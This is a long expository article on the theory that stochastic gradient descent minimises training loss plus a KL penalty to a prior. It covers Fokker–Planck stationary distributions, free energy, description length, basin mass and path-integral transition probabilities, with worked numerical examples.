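# Stochastic gradient descent as a local minimiser of training loss plus a KL penalty to a prior

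## Gradient noise, free energy and priors over weights

Variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) are used to train almost every neural network. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means changing the weights until the network's outputs on a set of examples match the known answers. SGD does this in small steps, each computed from a small random sample of the examples. Sampling saves a great deal of computation, but it also makes every step slightly wrong in a random direction. According to a line of theory from 2017 onwards, these errors change what SGD minimises, from the error on the training examples to that error plus a penalty on the complexity of the weights.

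### The update and its noise

Write w for the list of all the weights and ℓᵢ(w) for the network's error on training example i. In classification this error is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. With N examples, the training loss is the average

L(w) = (1/N) Σ ℓᵢ(w).

The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so plain gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of it at each step. SGD uses the average gradient over a batch of B randomly drawn examples instead:

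w_{k+1} = w_k − η · (1/B) Σ_{i in batch} ∇ℓᵢ(w_k).

The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Practitioners often add weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each update. This amounts to descending on the regularised loss U(w) = L(w) + (γ/2)|w|², where γ sets how strongly the weights shrink.

At a minimum of the loss L, the gradient is zero and small changes to the weights do not lower the loss. How much they raise it depends on the curvature H, the matrix of second derivatives of L (the Hessian). A displacement δ from the minimum adds about ½ δᵀHδ. With a single weight, a displacement of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss at a flat minimum with curvature 1, and 0.5 at a sharp minimum with curvature 100. For a real network, H has as many rows as there are weights, often millions, and away from a minimum it can have directions of negative curvature. Researchers therefore often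 substitute the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how much the network's predicted probabilities change when the weights change. Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019) point out in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* that the two matrices nearly coincide once the network classifies almost all its training examples correctly.

Gradient noise is the difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient. It averages to zero because every example is equally likely to enter the batch. Its size depends on how much the gradients of single examples vary. Let C(w) be their covariance matrix at weights w. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017) derive in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Performs Variational Inference, Converges to Limit Cycles* that the average of B independent draws has covariance C(w)/B. If no example can enter the same batch twice, the covariance is also multiplied by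 about 1 − B/N, where N is the number of training examples, and the noise disappears when the batch is the whole training set.

### From discrete steps to continuous time

Most of the theory replaces the discrete steps with a stochastic differential equation,

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2D) dW,

where W is Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose increments over a time Δt are Gaussian with variance Δt in each direction. Physicists use the same equation for a particle that slides down an energy landscape while the molecules of a warm fluid knock it about. D is the temperature.

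To find D, compare one step of SGD with a short run of the equation. The SGD step moves the weights by −η∇U plus a random part, which is η times the gradient noise and so has covariance η²C/B. Now let the equation run for a time Δt = η. To first order its drift is also −η∇U, and its random part has covariance 2Dη in every direction. The random parts match only if C is the same multiple of the identity matrix everywhere, C = cI, which means that the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point. In that case 2Dη = η²c/B, and therefore

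D = ηc/(2B).

Doubling the learning rate doubles the temperature, and doubling the batch size halves it.

A toy problem from *Stochastic modified equations and adaptive stochastic gradient algorithms* (Li, Tai and E, 2015) satisfies the condition exactly. It has one weight, w, and two training examples with losses (w − 1)² − 1 and (w + 1)² − 1, so the training loss is w². The two gradients are 2w − 2 and 2w + 2. With one example per batch, the noise is therefore +2 or −2 at every w, which gives c = 4 and D = 2η. Li and colleagues started from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.005. Their formula, which includes a small correction for the finite step size, predicts a change of regime at about 264 steps. Before that the weight mostly descends, and afterwards it fluctuates around zero with a variance close to η. The mean and spread over 5,000 simulated runs agreed well with the prediction.

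Li and colleagues also proved that if the losses are smooth and do not grow too fast, averages computed from SGD and from the equation differ by at most a constant times η over any fixed period of time. The equation approximates the distribution of SGD's weights, but individual runs of the two follow unrelated paths. The theorem uses the true noise covariance C(w), so uniform noise is an extra assumption.

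The result gives only limited support to the KL claim. According to *Error analysis for stochastic gradient optimization schemes using modified equations* (2024), the equation without noise already has an error of order η, so adding the noise term does not improve the order. The effects of the noise on such averages, such as the variance in the toy problem, are also of order η, so the error may be as large as the effects being modelled. To reduce the error to order η², Li and colleagues also had to change the drift, replacing U with U + (η/4)|∇U|². The papers behind the KL claim keep the noise but drop this correction. The theorem also covers only a fixed stretch of time, and its constant may grow with the length of that stretch, so it does not settle what happens when training continues indefinitely. In practice, many training runs shuffle the examples and go through all of them before repeating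 any, which makes successive batches dependent. For that case, *Modified Equations for Stochastic Optimization* (2025) proposes a different class of models, Young differential equations.

### What a weight costs to describe

Because the steps are random, the weights after any number of them have a probability distribution, here Q(w). Its entropy,

S(Q) = −E_Q[log Q(w)],

measures how spread out it is (E_Q is the average over weights drawn from Q). For a Gaussian in one dimension with standard deviation σ, the entropy is log σ plus a constant. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares Q with a second distribution P:

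KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log Q(w) − log P(w)].

The KL divergence between two distributions Q and P is never negative, is zero only when they are equal, and generally changes when Q and P are swapped. Here P is the prior, a distribution over weights fixed before seeing the data.

Both quantities are code lengths. The best code for a set of outcomes uses −log p nats for an outcome of probability p, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. If the values follow Q, a code built for P uses on average KL(Q‖P) more nats per value than the best code for Q.

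Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, turned this into a theory of learning. In their setup, a sender knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training examples, and a receiver knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network and transmits its weights and then its errors, so that the receiver can reconstruct every output. The best network is the one that makes the whole message shortest. If the code for the weights comes from a Gaussian prior centred on zero, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with its square, and minimising the message length amounts to training with weight decay. But this code transmits every weight to the same fine precision, including weights that could change a lot without affecting the predictions.

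Hinton and van Camp improved on this scheme by giving each weight a Gaussian distribution Q instead of a single value. They used what they called the "bits back" argument to calculate the description length of such a weight. The sender uses a string of random bits to pick a precise value w from Q, then transmits w with a code based on the prior P. This message has length −log P(w) plus a large constant for the fine precision. Once the receiver has reconstructed the correct outputs, he can run the same training algorithm, recover Q, and work out which random bits the sender used. Because he receives those bits too, their length, −log Q(w) plus the same constant, is subtracted from the length of the message. Averaged over Q, the net description length of the weight is KL(Q‖P).

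Specifying a weight more precisely takes more bits. For a standard Gaussian prior and a weight with mean 0.5, the KL divergence is 4.2 nats (6.1 bits) if the weight must be specified to within a standard deviation of 0.01, but 1.9 nats (2.8 bits) if 0.1 is enough. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* that a flat minimum takes fewer bits to specify than a sharp one, which requires high-precision weights, because many weights at a flat minimum can be imprecise. Their algorithm looked for the largest box in weight space within which the error stays small, and it did not depend on choosing a good prior in advance.

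Hinton and van Camp tried their method on a small problem, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 105 training cases with a network of 521 weights. On a scale where guessing the average scores 1, the test error was 0.286, against 0.967 for the same network with no penalty and 0.317 for carefully tuned weight decay. They also reported that the shortest message of all came from a useless network that gave the average answer for every molecule. To keep the optimisation from falling into that solution, they multiplied the penalty on the weights by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in stages. This factor, which sets the trade-off between fit and complexity, therefore mattered a good deal, even though the theory fixes it at 1.

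### Free energy

Call that exchange rate β. The free energy of a weight distribution is then

F(Q) = E_Q[L(w)] + β KL(Q‖P).

The name comes from physics, where the Helmholtz free energy is the expected energy minus temperature times entropy. The two definitions agree when the prior is uniform. Suppose that P has the constant density 1/V over a bounded region of volume V. Then −log P(w) = log V everywhere in the region, and

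KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[log Q(w)] + log V = −S(Q) + log V.

If the prior is uniform over a bounded region of volume V, the free energy becomes E_Q[L] − βS(Q) + β log V, where S(Q) is the entropy of Q. The last term is the same for every Q, so it doesn't affect which Q is best. When β = 0, the best Q puts all its probability on the lowest point of the loss. As β grows, the best Q spreads out and its average loss rises. The region has to be bounded because a constant density over an infinite space cannot integrate to one.

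A Gaussian prior with variance λ² in each direction can be used over the whole weight space. Its −log P(w) is |w|²/(2λ²) plus a constant, so the free energy is E_Q[L + (β/2λ²)|w|²] − βS(Q), up to a constant. The expression in square brackets is the regularised loss U with γ = β/λ², so the Gaussian prior contributes the same term as weight decay.

Under uniform noise, β is the temperature D in the stationary distribution, but the definition of temperature varies. Several authors define it as proportional to η/B. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025) instead measure the average loss and the entropy of the weights at different learning rates, and take temperature to be the ratio of the change in loss to the change in entropy. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described...* (Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues,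 2025), which compares SGD with an ideal gas, Fioresi and colleagues estimated temperature from how vigorously individual weights move. They gave each layer of a network its own temperature and found that it depended on the training settings in a more complicated way than η/B.

### The claim and its two forms

The claim about SGD is that, without any instruction to do so, it favours weights with a low value of

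E_Q[L(w)] + β KL(Q‖P).

In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) proposed deliberately adding the KL term to the loss, and remarked that ordinary SGD already contains something very similar. Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018) gave the step-by-step version in *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*, as did Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*.

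The purpose of these papers was to predict when fine-tuning succeeds. Engineers routinely take a network trained for one task, such as telling cats from dogs, and continue its training on another, such as finding tumours in mammograms. This sometimes works, but there was no good way to know beforehand. The papers define the distance between two tasks as the additional complexity that a network must acquire to solve the second after the first. This distance is asymmetric, which is appropriate because moving from a hard task to an easy one is usually simpler than the reverse. But distance alone does not predict whether fine-tuning will succeed. A network trained on slightly blurred images may fail to adapt to sharp versions of the same images, although the two tasks are intuitively close. A prediction also requires the probability that SGD, starting from a solution of one task, reaches a solution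 of the other in the time available.

From this, Achille and colleagues developed the idea of a local learning algorithm in their 2019 paper. At each step, the algorithm moves from the current Q to whichever distribution within a small distance ε has the lowest E_Q[L] + β KL(Q‖P). They argue that SGD is a noisy version of this procedure, with β proportional to the temperature. If they are right, lowering the learning rate during training, as is common, also lowers β, the weight on the complexity penalty.

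The notation can mislead because the 2018 paper takes L to be the average loss over the examples, while the 2019 paper takes it to be the sum. For 50,000 examples, the same trade-off therefore corresponds to values of β that differ by a factor of 50,000. A more fundamental difference is the meaning of the distribution in the formula. In the 2019 paper, Q is a choice of code that describes how imprecisely one could store the final weights, and the paper warns against confusing it with the distribution that SGD produces. For Chaudhari and Soatto, the distribution in the formula is the one that SGD produces.

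Chaudhari and Soatto describe where SGD ends up after long training, while Achille and colleagues describe where it is likely to go in a given time. Chaudhari and Soatto study the stationary distribution, which is the distribution of the weights once it has stopped changing under a fixed learning rate. It minimises a free energy with a uniform prior, and under uniform noise the energy term is the training loss itself. It doesn't depend on the starting point or the training time. Achille and colleagues study the transition probability, which is the probability density of being at weights w_f at time t_f after starting from w_0. They split it into a static part, which depends only on the two end points, and a dynamic part, which sums over all the paths between them. They derive the preference for low loss plus KL from the static part.

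The finite-time form is the one that matters for fine-tuning, because nobody trains a network long enough for its weights to stop depending on where they started. The long-run form does not imply the finite-time form. For example, a loss may have two equally deep valleys, one wide and one narrow, separated by a high ridge. The stationary distribution puts most of its probability in the wide valley, but a run that starts at the bottom of the narrow one may stay there until training stops.

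## The stationary distribution under uniform noise

When the gradient noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point, the long-run form of the claim is a theorem about the equation dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2D) dW, and the proof takes a few lines. The proof also determines the weight β on the KL term and the width of the prior, both of which the general formula leaves unspecified.

### The Fokker–Planck equation

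Imagine a very large number of training runs with the same settings and different random batches. Let Q(w) be the density of runs around the weights w at a given time. Runs do not appear or disappear, so the density in a region changes only when runs cross its boundary. The flux J, which is the net flow of runs through a point, has two parts:

J = −Q∇U − D∇Q.

The first part is the drift down the regularised loss U. The second comes from the noise. Random kicks send more runs out of a crowded region than into it, so there is a net flow towards lower density, in proportion to D. The density rises wherever more flows in than out, ∂Q/∂t = −∇·J, and this gives the Fokker–Planck equation:

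∂Q/∂t = ∇·(Q∇U) + D∇²Q.

If the flux is zero everywhere, the density stays as it is. The density that achieves this is

Q_∞(w) = exp(−U(w)/D) / Z,

where the constant Z = ∫ exp(−U(w)/D) dw makes the total probability one. To check, differentiate: ∇Q_∞ = −Q_∞∇U/D. The noise part of the flux, −D∇Q_∞, is then +Q_∞∇U, which cancels the drift exactly. Physicists call Q_∞ the Gibbs distribution. Jordan, Kinderlehrer and Otto (1998) note in *The Variational Formulation of the Fokker-Planck Equation* that it is the only stationary distribution, as long as U grows fast enough at large distances for Z to be finite.

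In the toy problem of Li, Tai and E, the training loss is w² and the temperature is 2η, so the formula gives a stationary density proportional to exp(−w²/(2η)). This is a Gaussian with variance η, which matches the variance in their simulated runs after the initial descent.

### Free energy falls during training

Write the free energy as F(Q) = E_Q[U] − D·S(Q), where S is the entropy. Since log Q_∞ = −U/D − log Z,

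D·KL(Q‖Q_∞) = D·E_Q[log Q] + E_Q[U] + D log Z = F(Q) + D log Z.

The last term is the same for every Q, and the KL divergence is smallest when Q = Q_∞, so Q_∞ has the lowest free energy of all distributions.

Free energy also falls at every moment on the way there. The flux can take the form J = −Q∇(U + D log Q), and differentiating F with respect to time gives

dF/dt = ∫ (U + D log Q) ∂Q/∂t dw = −∫ Q |∇(U + D log Q)|² dw.

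The second equality follows from integration by parts if no probability escapes through the boundary. The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when U + D log Q is constant, which means Q = Q_∞. Chaudhari and Soatto proved a version of this result for non-uniform noise, under a further assumption and with a different function in place of U.

These facts were well known before Jordan and colleagues showed that the fall is also the steepest possible. "Steepest" needs a way to measure how far apart two distributions are, and the right measure here is the Wasserstein distance. Think of two distributions as two heaps of sand. The squared Wasserstein distance is the average squared distance that the grains travel when the first heap turns into the second by the most economical route. Jordan and colleagues divided time into steps of length h. At each step they chose the distribution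 Q that minimises

½ d(Q, Q_previous)² + h F(Q),

where d is the Wasserstein distance. As h shrinks to zero, this sequence of choices converges to the solution of the Fokker–Planck equation.

The scheme closely resembles the local learning algorithm of Achille and colleagues, which at each step minimises the loss plus KL term within a small distance ε of the current distribution. They name the Wasserstein distance as a possible choice. So under uniform noise, a step-by-step version of the claim is true for a population of runs. It does not carry over directly to the Q of Achille and colleagues, which is a code for the weights of one trained network. The expected step of a single run at w is −η∇U(w), which has no complexity term; the entropy enters only because the noise spreads the runs out.

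### The KL penalty and its prior

To bring in the prior, let P be a Gaussian centred on zero with variance D/γ in each direction. A Gaussian prior acts like weight decay, and at this variance D·KL(Q‖P) contributes exactly the weight-decay term in U. Therefore

E_Q[L] + D·KL(Q‖P) = E_Q[L + (γ/2)|w|²] − D·S(Q) + constant = D·KL(Q‖Q_∞) + another constant.

Neither constant depends on Q, so the right-hand side is smallest when Q is the stationary distribution. The left-hand side is the quantity in the claim. Under uniform noise, SGD with weight decay therefore minimises loss plus a KL penalty in the long run. *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same fact as a product, with the stationary density proportional to P(w) exp(−L(w)/D).

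The training settings determine both free quantities:

β = D and λ² = D/γ,

where λ² is the variance of the prior. With D = 0.001 and γ = 0.0005, for example, the prior variance is 2. Doubling the learning rate doubles D, so the KL term counts twice as much, but the prior variance also doubles, to 4. The two changes cancel in the pull towards zero, which remains (γ/2)|w|². Only the reward for entropy grows.

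If the Gaussian prior has a different variance, the stationary distribution no longer minimises the sum. In their 2019 paper, Achille and colleagues instead give β = 2λ²γT, where T is their temperature. The extra factor of 2T cannot be right for this identity, because matching the quadratic terms requires β/(2λ²) = γ/2, so β = λ²γ.

P is also an unusual prior because its width depends on D = ηc/(2B), and so on the learning rate η, the batch size B and the variance c of single-example gradients. A prior in the strict sense must be independent of the training data, but c depends on that data. Harel and colleagues avoid this problem by studying gradient descent with artificial noise of a chosen strength.

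The falling free energy gives them a result for any moment of training. Suppose that the initial weights come from P itself. The KL term then starts at zero, and since the sum of the loss and D times the KL term never rises,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ (initial average loss − current average loss) / D.

If the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.1 at D = 0.001, the weights gain at most 590 nats of information relative to the prior, regardless of the number of weights or the length of training.

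From this, Harel and colleagues derive a limit on overfitting. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training examples, the average test error exceeds the average training error by at most

√[(E_P[L]/D + ln(1/δ)) / (2N)].

With 50,000 examples, an initial loss of 0.69, D = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 8 percentage points. At D = 1/N = 0.00002 it is about 59 points, which is worthless for a two-class problem, where guessing gives an error of 50%. In small two-class image tasks and a parity problem, Harel and colleagues could tune the noise so that the training error plus the limit stayed below 50%, though they say the limits are not yet tight. They also caution that more noise narrows the gap between training and test error but can raise the training error, so it need not improve the test error.

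### Training without weight decay

As γ goes to zero, the prior variance D/γ goes to infinity. The stationary density becomes proportional to exp(−L(w)/D), which cannot always be normalised. In classification, a network that labels every training example correctly can often lower its loss further by scaling up its weights. The loss then approaches zero far from the origin, exp(−L/D) approaches one, and Z is infinite. Free energy still decreases in this case, as Jordan and colleagues point out, but there is no stationary distribution, and the runs can keep spreading forever.

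A bounded domain removes the problem. Harel and colleagues confine the weights to a box with reflecting walls, and Chaudhari and Soatto assume a bounded region. The prior is then uniform over the domain, and the sum is again D·KL(Q‖Q_∞) plus a constant.

Normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, give a more natural bounded domain. They can make the loss depend only on the direction of the weight vector, and the set of all directions is a sphere. Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues studied networks where this holds for all the weights in their 2025 paper comparing SGD with an ideal gas. Assuming the noise is equally strong along every direction on the sphere, they derived a stationary density over weight directions proportional to exp(−L/D), with a uniform prior on the sphere.

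In networks with normalisation layers, weight decay cannot favour some directions of the weight vector over others, because it only shortens the vector. A shorter vector turns through a larger angle at each step, so stronger weight decay makes the directions noisier. At a constant learning rate, the length settles down and the temperature for the directions is then proportional to √(ηγ). Doubling either the weight decay or the learning rate therefore raises the coefficient of the KL term by about 41%. A simulation with three weights and artificial Gaussian noise matched the predicted average loss and entropy. Since normalisation layers are common, the Gaussian prior of variance D/γ is probably wrong for many of the weights in practical networks.

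### Density at a point and mass of a basin

The only local property that affects the stationary density at a point is the value of U there. The ratio of the density at a minimum A to the density at a minimum B is exp[(U_B − U_A)/D], whatever their curvatures. The density is therefore highest at the lowest minimum of the regularised loss, even if that minimum is extremely sharp.

Curvature matters when one asks for the probability of ending up somewhere in the region around a minimum, its basin mass. Near a minimum w*, the regularised loss is roughly U(w*) + ½ δᵀ(H + γI)δ, where δ is the displacement and I is the identity matrix. Laplace's approximation integrates exp(−U/D) as if this quadratic form held everywhere. The integrand is then a Gaussian bump of height exp(−U(w*)/D), and the volume under it is proportional to that height divided by √|H + γI|, where the bars denote the determinant.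 Moving the determinant into the exponent gives

basin mass ∝ exp(−[U(w*) + (D/2) log|H + γI|] / D).

Each minimum therefore competes with an effective loss, U plus half the temperature times the log-determinant of the curvature. (The same log-determinant appears in the KL divergence between a Gaussian fitted to the basin and the prior.)

A one-dimensional example with negligible weight decay shows the trade-off. A sharp minimum has loss 0 and curvature 100, and a flat one has loss 0.02 and curvature 1. The sharp basin's mass is proportional to 1/√100 = 0.1, and the flat basin's to exp(−0.02/D).

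| Temperature D | Density at the sharp minimum, relative to the flat one | Share of mass in the flat basin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 79% |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 57% |
| 0.0087 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.005 | 55 | 15% |
| 0.002 | 22,000 | 0.05% |

At D = 0.01 the bottom of the sharp valley is more than seven times as probable as the bottom of the flat one, but most runs are in the flat valley because it is ten times as wide. The two basins hold equal mass at D = 0.02/ln 10, or about 0.0087. At lower temperatures the small difference in loss outweighs the difference in width, and the sharp basin holds more mass. Whether SGD favours flat basins can therefore depend on the learning rate, but flatness never raises the stationary density at the minimum itself.

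Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017) derived the general formula for two basins in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, and concluded that a higher ratio of learning rate to batch size favours wide minima over deep ones. The exponent in their formula should be four times larger for the temperature they define, which changes the numbers but not the conclusion.

In a real network the determinant multiplies the curvatures of many directions, so small differences compound. If two minima have the same loss but one has 1% more curvature in each of 1,000 directions, the sharper minimum's basin has about 1/145 as much mass as the other's.

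The approximation works poorly in directions with no curvature. Zhang, Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *Energy-entropy competition and the effectiveness of stochastic gradient descent in machine learning*, warn that it assumes non-zero eigenvalues, which may not hold when a network has more weights than training examples. At the solutions they found for a small network, about a tenth of the Hessian's eigenvalues were slightly negative, and they had to discard these and the smallest positive ones. Weight decay helps because it adds γ to every eigenvalue. In a completely flat direction, the basin then has a standard deviation of √(D/γ), the same as the prior. But a long valley in a real network may bend, and a quadratic form would then describe it poorly.

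### SGD near one minimum as Bayesian inference

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, treated the simpler case of runs that stay near a single minimum. They assumed a quadratic loss and Gaussian noise with the same covariance C throughout the region, though not necessarily the same strength in every direction. The stationary distribution is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, and its covariance Σ satisfies

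ΣH + HΣ = (η/B) C,

where H here includes any weight decay. For uniform noise, C = cI, the solution is Σ = D·H⁻¹. The runs spread widely along flat directions and stay close to the minimum along sharp ones. On a linear regression problem with data on wine quality, the covariance of the actual SGD weights closely matched the prediction.

Mandt and colleagues wanted to use SGD to sample, with little compute, from a Bayesian posterior, which combines a prior over weights with evidence from the data. If the loss is minus the log-probability of the labels, the posterior is proportional to exp(−N·U(w)), with the prior included in U. The stationary distribution is proportional to exp(−U(w)/D), so the two are equal when D = 1/N. More generally, Mandt and colleagues derived the learning rate that brings the stationary distribution closest to the posterior in KL divergence, and for uniform noise their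 formula reduces to this condition. Their method minimises a KL divergence through the choice of learning rate, whereas in the free-energy result the learning rate is already given and the KL divergence of the population of runs from Q_∞ falls over time.

The condition D = 1/N also connects the temperature to description length. Multiplying the free energy by N turns the average loss into the total loss over the training set and gives the KL term a weight of N·D. At D = 1/N this weight is 1, as in Hinton and van Camp's message-length theory. For 50,000 examples, this temperature is 0.00002. A run at D = 0.001 is 50 times hotter, so it puts 50 times as much weight on the KL term as minimising message length would. Zhang and colleagues found the corresponding trade-off in the posterior itself, where the weight on the average log-curvature per direction is proportional to the number of parameters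 divided by the number of examples. Wide minima are therefore favoured most when there are few examples per parameter.

Momentum is a common variant of SGD in which each step carries over a fraction μ of the previous one. In this setting, it changes only the temperature. According to Mandt and colleagues, the covariance keeps its shape but is multiplied by 1/(1 − μ). With the usual μ = 0.9 it grows tenfold, so comparisons of temperature between experiments have to account for momentum.

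### Conditions for the result

The continuous equation is accurate only when the steps are small relative to the curvature. For a single weight with curvature h and uniform noise, solving the discrete update exactly gives a stationary variance of D/h divided by (1 − ηh/2), while the continuous equation gives D/h. The two agree when ηh is far below 2. At ηh = 1 the true variance is twice the prediction, and above 2 the runs diverge even without noise. The sharp minimum in the example, with curvature 100, can therefore hold runs only if the learning rate is below 0.02. This instability makes large steps disfavour sharp minima independently of any entropy effect.

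The exact identity also requires the noise to be Gaussian and uniform. In their 2018 paper, Achille and colleagues acknowledge that the noise in standard networks is neither, but they keep the assumption because it simplifies the analysis and still gives useful intuitions. Chaudhari and Soatto show that SGD minimises the average of some function together with an entropy term, and that this function is the training loss only if the noise is uniform. If the noise acts in only some directions, the runs may also collapse onto a surface with fewer dimensions than the weight space. Their distribution then has no density, and its KL divergence from any Gaussian or uniform prior over the whole space is infinite.

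Finally, training must last long enough for runs to cross between basins, which is harder to achieve when Laplace's approximation is accurate. The approximation is accurate at low temperature, when the distribution has a narrow peak in each basin and almost no probability on the ridges between them. But the typical time to cross a ridge grows exponentially with its height divided by D. Jastrzębski and colleagues therefore assume a vanishing ratio of learning rate to batch size and exponentially long training, and say that these assumptions are too restrictive for the result to transfer directly to practice.

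The formula for dF/dt shows why the free energy can stall above its minimum. Suppose the runs have settled within each of two valleys, but the proportion of runs in each valley is wrong. Then U + D log Q is constant inside each valley but differs between them, so its gradient is non-zero only around the ridge. Hardly any runs are there, so the free energy falls extremely slowly.

Lowering the learning rate during training makes this more likely. In the example, if a population of runs reaches the stationary distribution at D = 0.01 and D is then lowered quickly to 0.002, about 57% of the runs remain in the flat valley. The stationary distribution at D = 0.002 would put 0.05% there.

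## The static and dynamic parts of the transition probability

For a run of limited length t, the relevant quantity is the transition probability p(w_f, t | w_0). Achille, Mbeng and Soatto (2018) derive its split into a static and a dynamic part in *The Dynamics of Differential Learning I*, an earlier version of *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks*. The split is exact when the noise is uniform. Physicists had already used it for molecules that change shape.

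### The weight of a path

Divide the time t into many short steps of length Δ. During one step the equation dw = −∇U dt + √(2D) dW moves the weights from w_k to a random point w_{k+1}. This point has a Gaussian distribution with mean w_k − Δ∇U(w_k) and variance 2DΔ in each direction, so its density is proportional to

exp(−|w_{k+1} − w_k + Δ∇U(w_k)|² / (4DΔ)).

The kicks in different steps are independent. The density of a whole sequence of points is therefore the product of the one-step densities, and the exponents add up:

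exp(−(1/4D) Σ |δ_k/Δ + ∇U(w_k)|² Δ), where δ_k = w_{k+1} − w_k.

As Δ shrinks, the sum becomes an integral over time, and the path weight is exp(−(1/4D) ∫ |ẇ + ∇U|² dt), where ẇ is the velocity. *Transporting Baguettes With Minimal Action* (2025) derives the same expression by the same steps. Physicists call the integral the Onsager–Machlup action. It is zero for a path that follows gradient descent exactly, ẇ = −∇U, and grows with every departure from that velocity. The transition probability is the integral of the path weight over all possible positions of the intermediate points, with the two end points fixed. The limit of this integral as Δ shrinks is a path integral.

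### Separating the end points from the path

Expanding the square gives three sums:

Σ |δ_k|²/(4DΔ) + Σ δ_k·∇U(w_k)/(2D) + Σ |∇U(w_k)|²Δ/(4D).

The middle sum is the cross term, and the split depends on it. In ordinary calculus, δ·∇U is the change in U over a small step, so the changes along the path would add up to U(w_f) − U(w_0). For a random path this is not quite right. The squared length of a random step is proportional to Δ, not Δ², so second-order terms survive however short the steps are. To second order, the change in U over one step is δ·∇U + ½ δᵀ∇∇U δ, where ∇∇U is the matrix of second derivatives of U. The square of each component of δ averages 2DΔ, so the last term averages DΔ∇²U, where ∇²U is the sum of the second derivatives over all the weights. Summing over the steps gives

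Σ δ_k·∇U(w_k) → U(w_f) − U(w_0) − D ∫ ∇²U dt.

Substituting this into the path weight and integrating over paths gives the split:

p(w_f, t | w_0) = exp(−[U(w_f) − U(w_0)]/2D) × R(w_f, w_0; t),

R(w_f, w_0; t) = ∫ exp(−(1/2D) ∫₀ᵗ (½|ẇ|² + V(w)) ds) 𝒟w,

V(w) = ½|∇U|² − D∇²U.

The exponential in front is the static part. R is the dynamic part, which Achille and colleagues call reachability. 𝒟w stands for the integral over all paths, including the constant factors from the Gaussian steps.

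The 2018 paper's derivation uses Stratonovich's convention for random integrals. In that convention the cross term obeys ordinary calculus and the curvature correction is part of the path weight from the start, but the result is the same. The shorter workshop version, *The Dynamic Distance Between Learning Tasks* by Achille, Mbeng and Soatto, defines the drift as +∇U, which would push the weights toward higher loss. This is a sign error, because the paper's static part and V are correct only for the drift −∇U.

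The curvature correction has caused confusion in physics too. According to *Efficient Dynamic Importance Sampling of Rare Events in One Dimension*, Onsager and Machlup's original action lacked it, and later work by Stratonovich and by Graham showed that including it makes the path integral agree with the Fokker–Planck equation. In *Stochastic actions for diffusive dynamics*, Adib (2007) compared the direct sum over steps, which has no second derivative, with the expanded form, which has one. Both forms describe random paths correctly, and on a simulated random path in the potential x⁴/4 their values agreed to five significant digits. On a smooth sine curve, the difference was as large as the values themselves.

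The split also requires the noise covariance to be the same at every position and in every direction. Otherwise, the cross term contains the gradient multiplied by the inverse of that covariance. This product is usually not the gradient of any function, so its integral depends on the route. A path integral still exists, but it does not in general contain a factor that depends only on U at the end points. *Stochastic Gradient Flow Dynamics of Test Risk and its Exact Solution* (2024) sets up a path integral for learning problems with noise that varies with position and time.

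### Path length, gradient and curvature

The term ½|ẇ|² makes a path contribute less to the dynamic part if it takes a long detour in a short time. With no loss, V is zero and R is the density of free diffusion, which falls as exp(−|w_f − w_0|²/(4Dt)).

The term ½|∇U|² lowers the weight of paths that spend time on steep slopes. It does not depend on the height of the loss, so it does not lower the weight of paths that stay on a flat plateau, even if the loss there is high.

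At the bottom of a minimum the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains and V = −D∇²U, which is lowest where the minimum is sharpest. With one weight and D = 0.01, V is −1 at a minimum with curvature 100 and −0.01 at one with curvature 1. *Dominant Reaction Pathways in High Dimensional Systems* (Autieri, Faccioli and colleagues, 2008) explains the difference using the probability that the system is still at the same point after a very short time dt, which is proportional to exp(−V dt/2D). This probability is lower in a broad minimum than in a narrow one, because more of the nearby points have almost the same energy and the system soon drifts to one of them.

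V is lower at a sharp minimum, so each path that stays there has more weight, but fewer paths stay close to the bottom. In a quadratic basin, these two effects exactly cancel over long times. The value of V at a minimum therefore doesn't show which basin holds more runs.

### The most likely path

The path with the largest weight minimises ∫ (½|ẇ|² + V) ds between fixed end points. *Action-Minimization Meets Generative Modeling* (2025) calls this the stochastic analogue of the principle of least action in physics. Its solution satisfies

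ẅ = ∇V(w),

where ẅ is the acceleration. This is Newton's equation for a particle of unit mass moving in the landscape −V. In that landscape the minima of the loss become hilltops, as *Large deviation function for the entropy production* (2012) shows for a cosine potential. The particle leaves one hilltop slowly, speeds up, and slows down again as it approaches the next.

Achille and colleagues describe the curvature term as a drag that slows motion along the path where the loss is sharply curved. The term does reduce the speed there, but unlike friction it conserves the energy E = ½|ẇ|² − V along the path. The time available determines the value of E. Autieri and colleagues point out that when the time is short, E is large and the path approaches a straight line regardless of the landscape.

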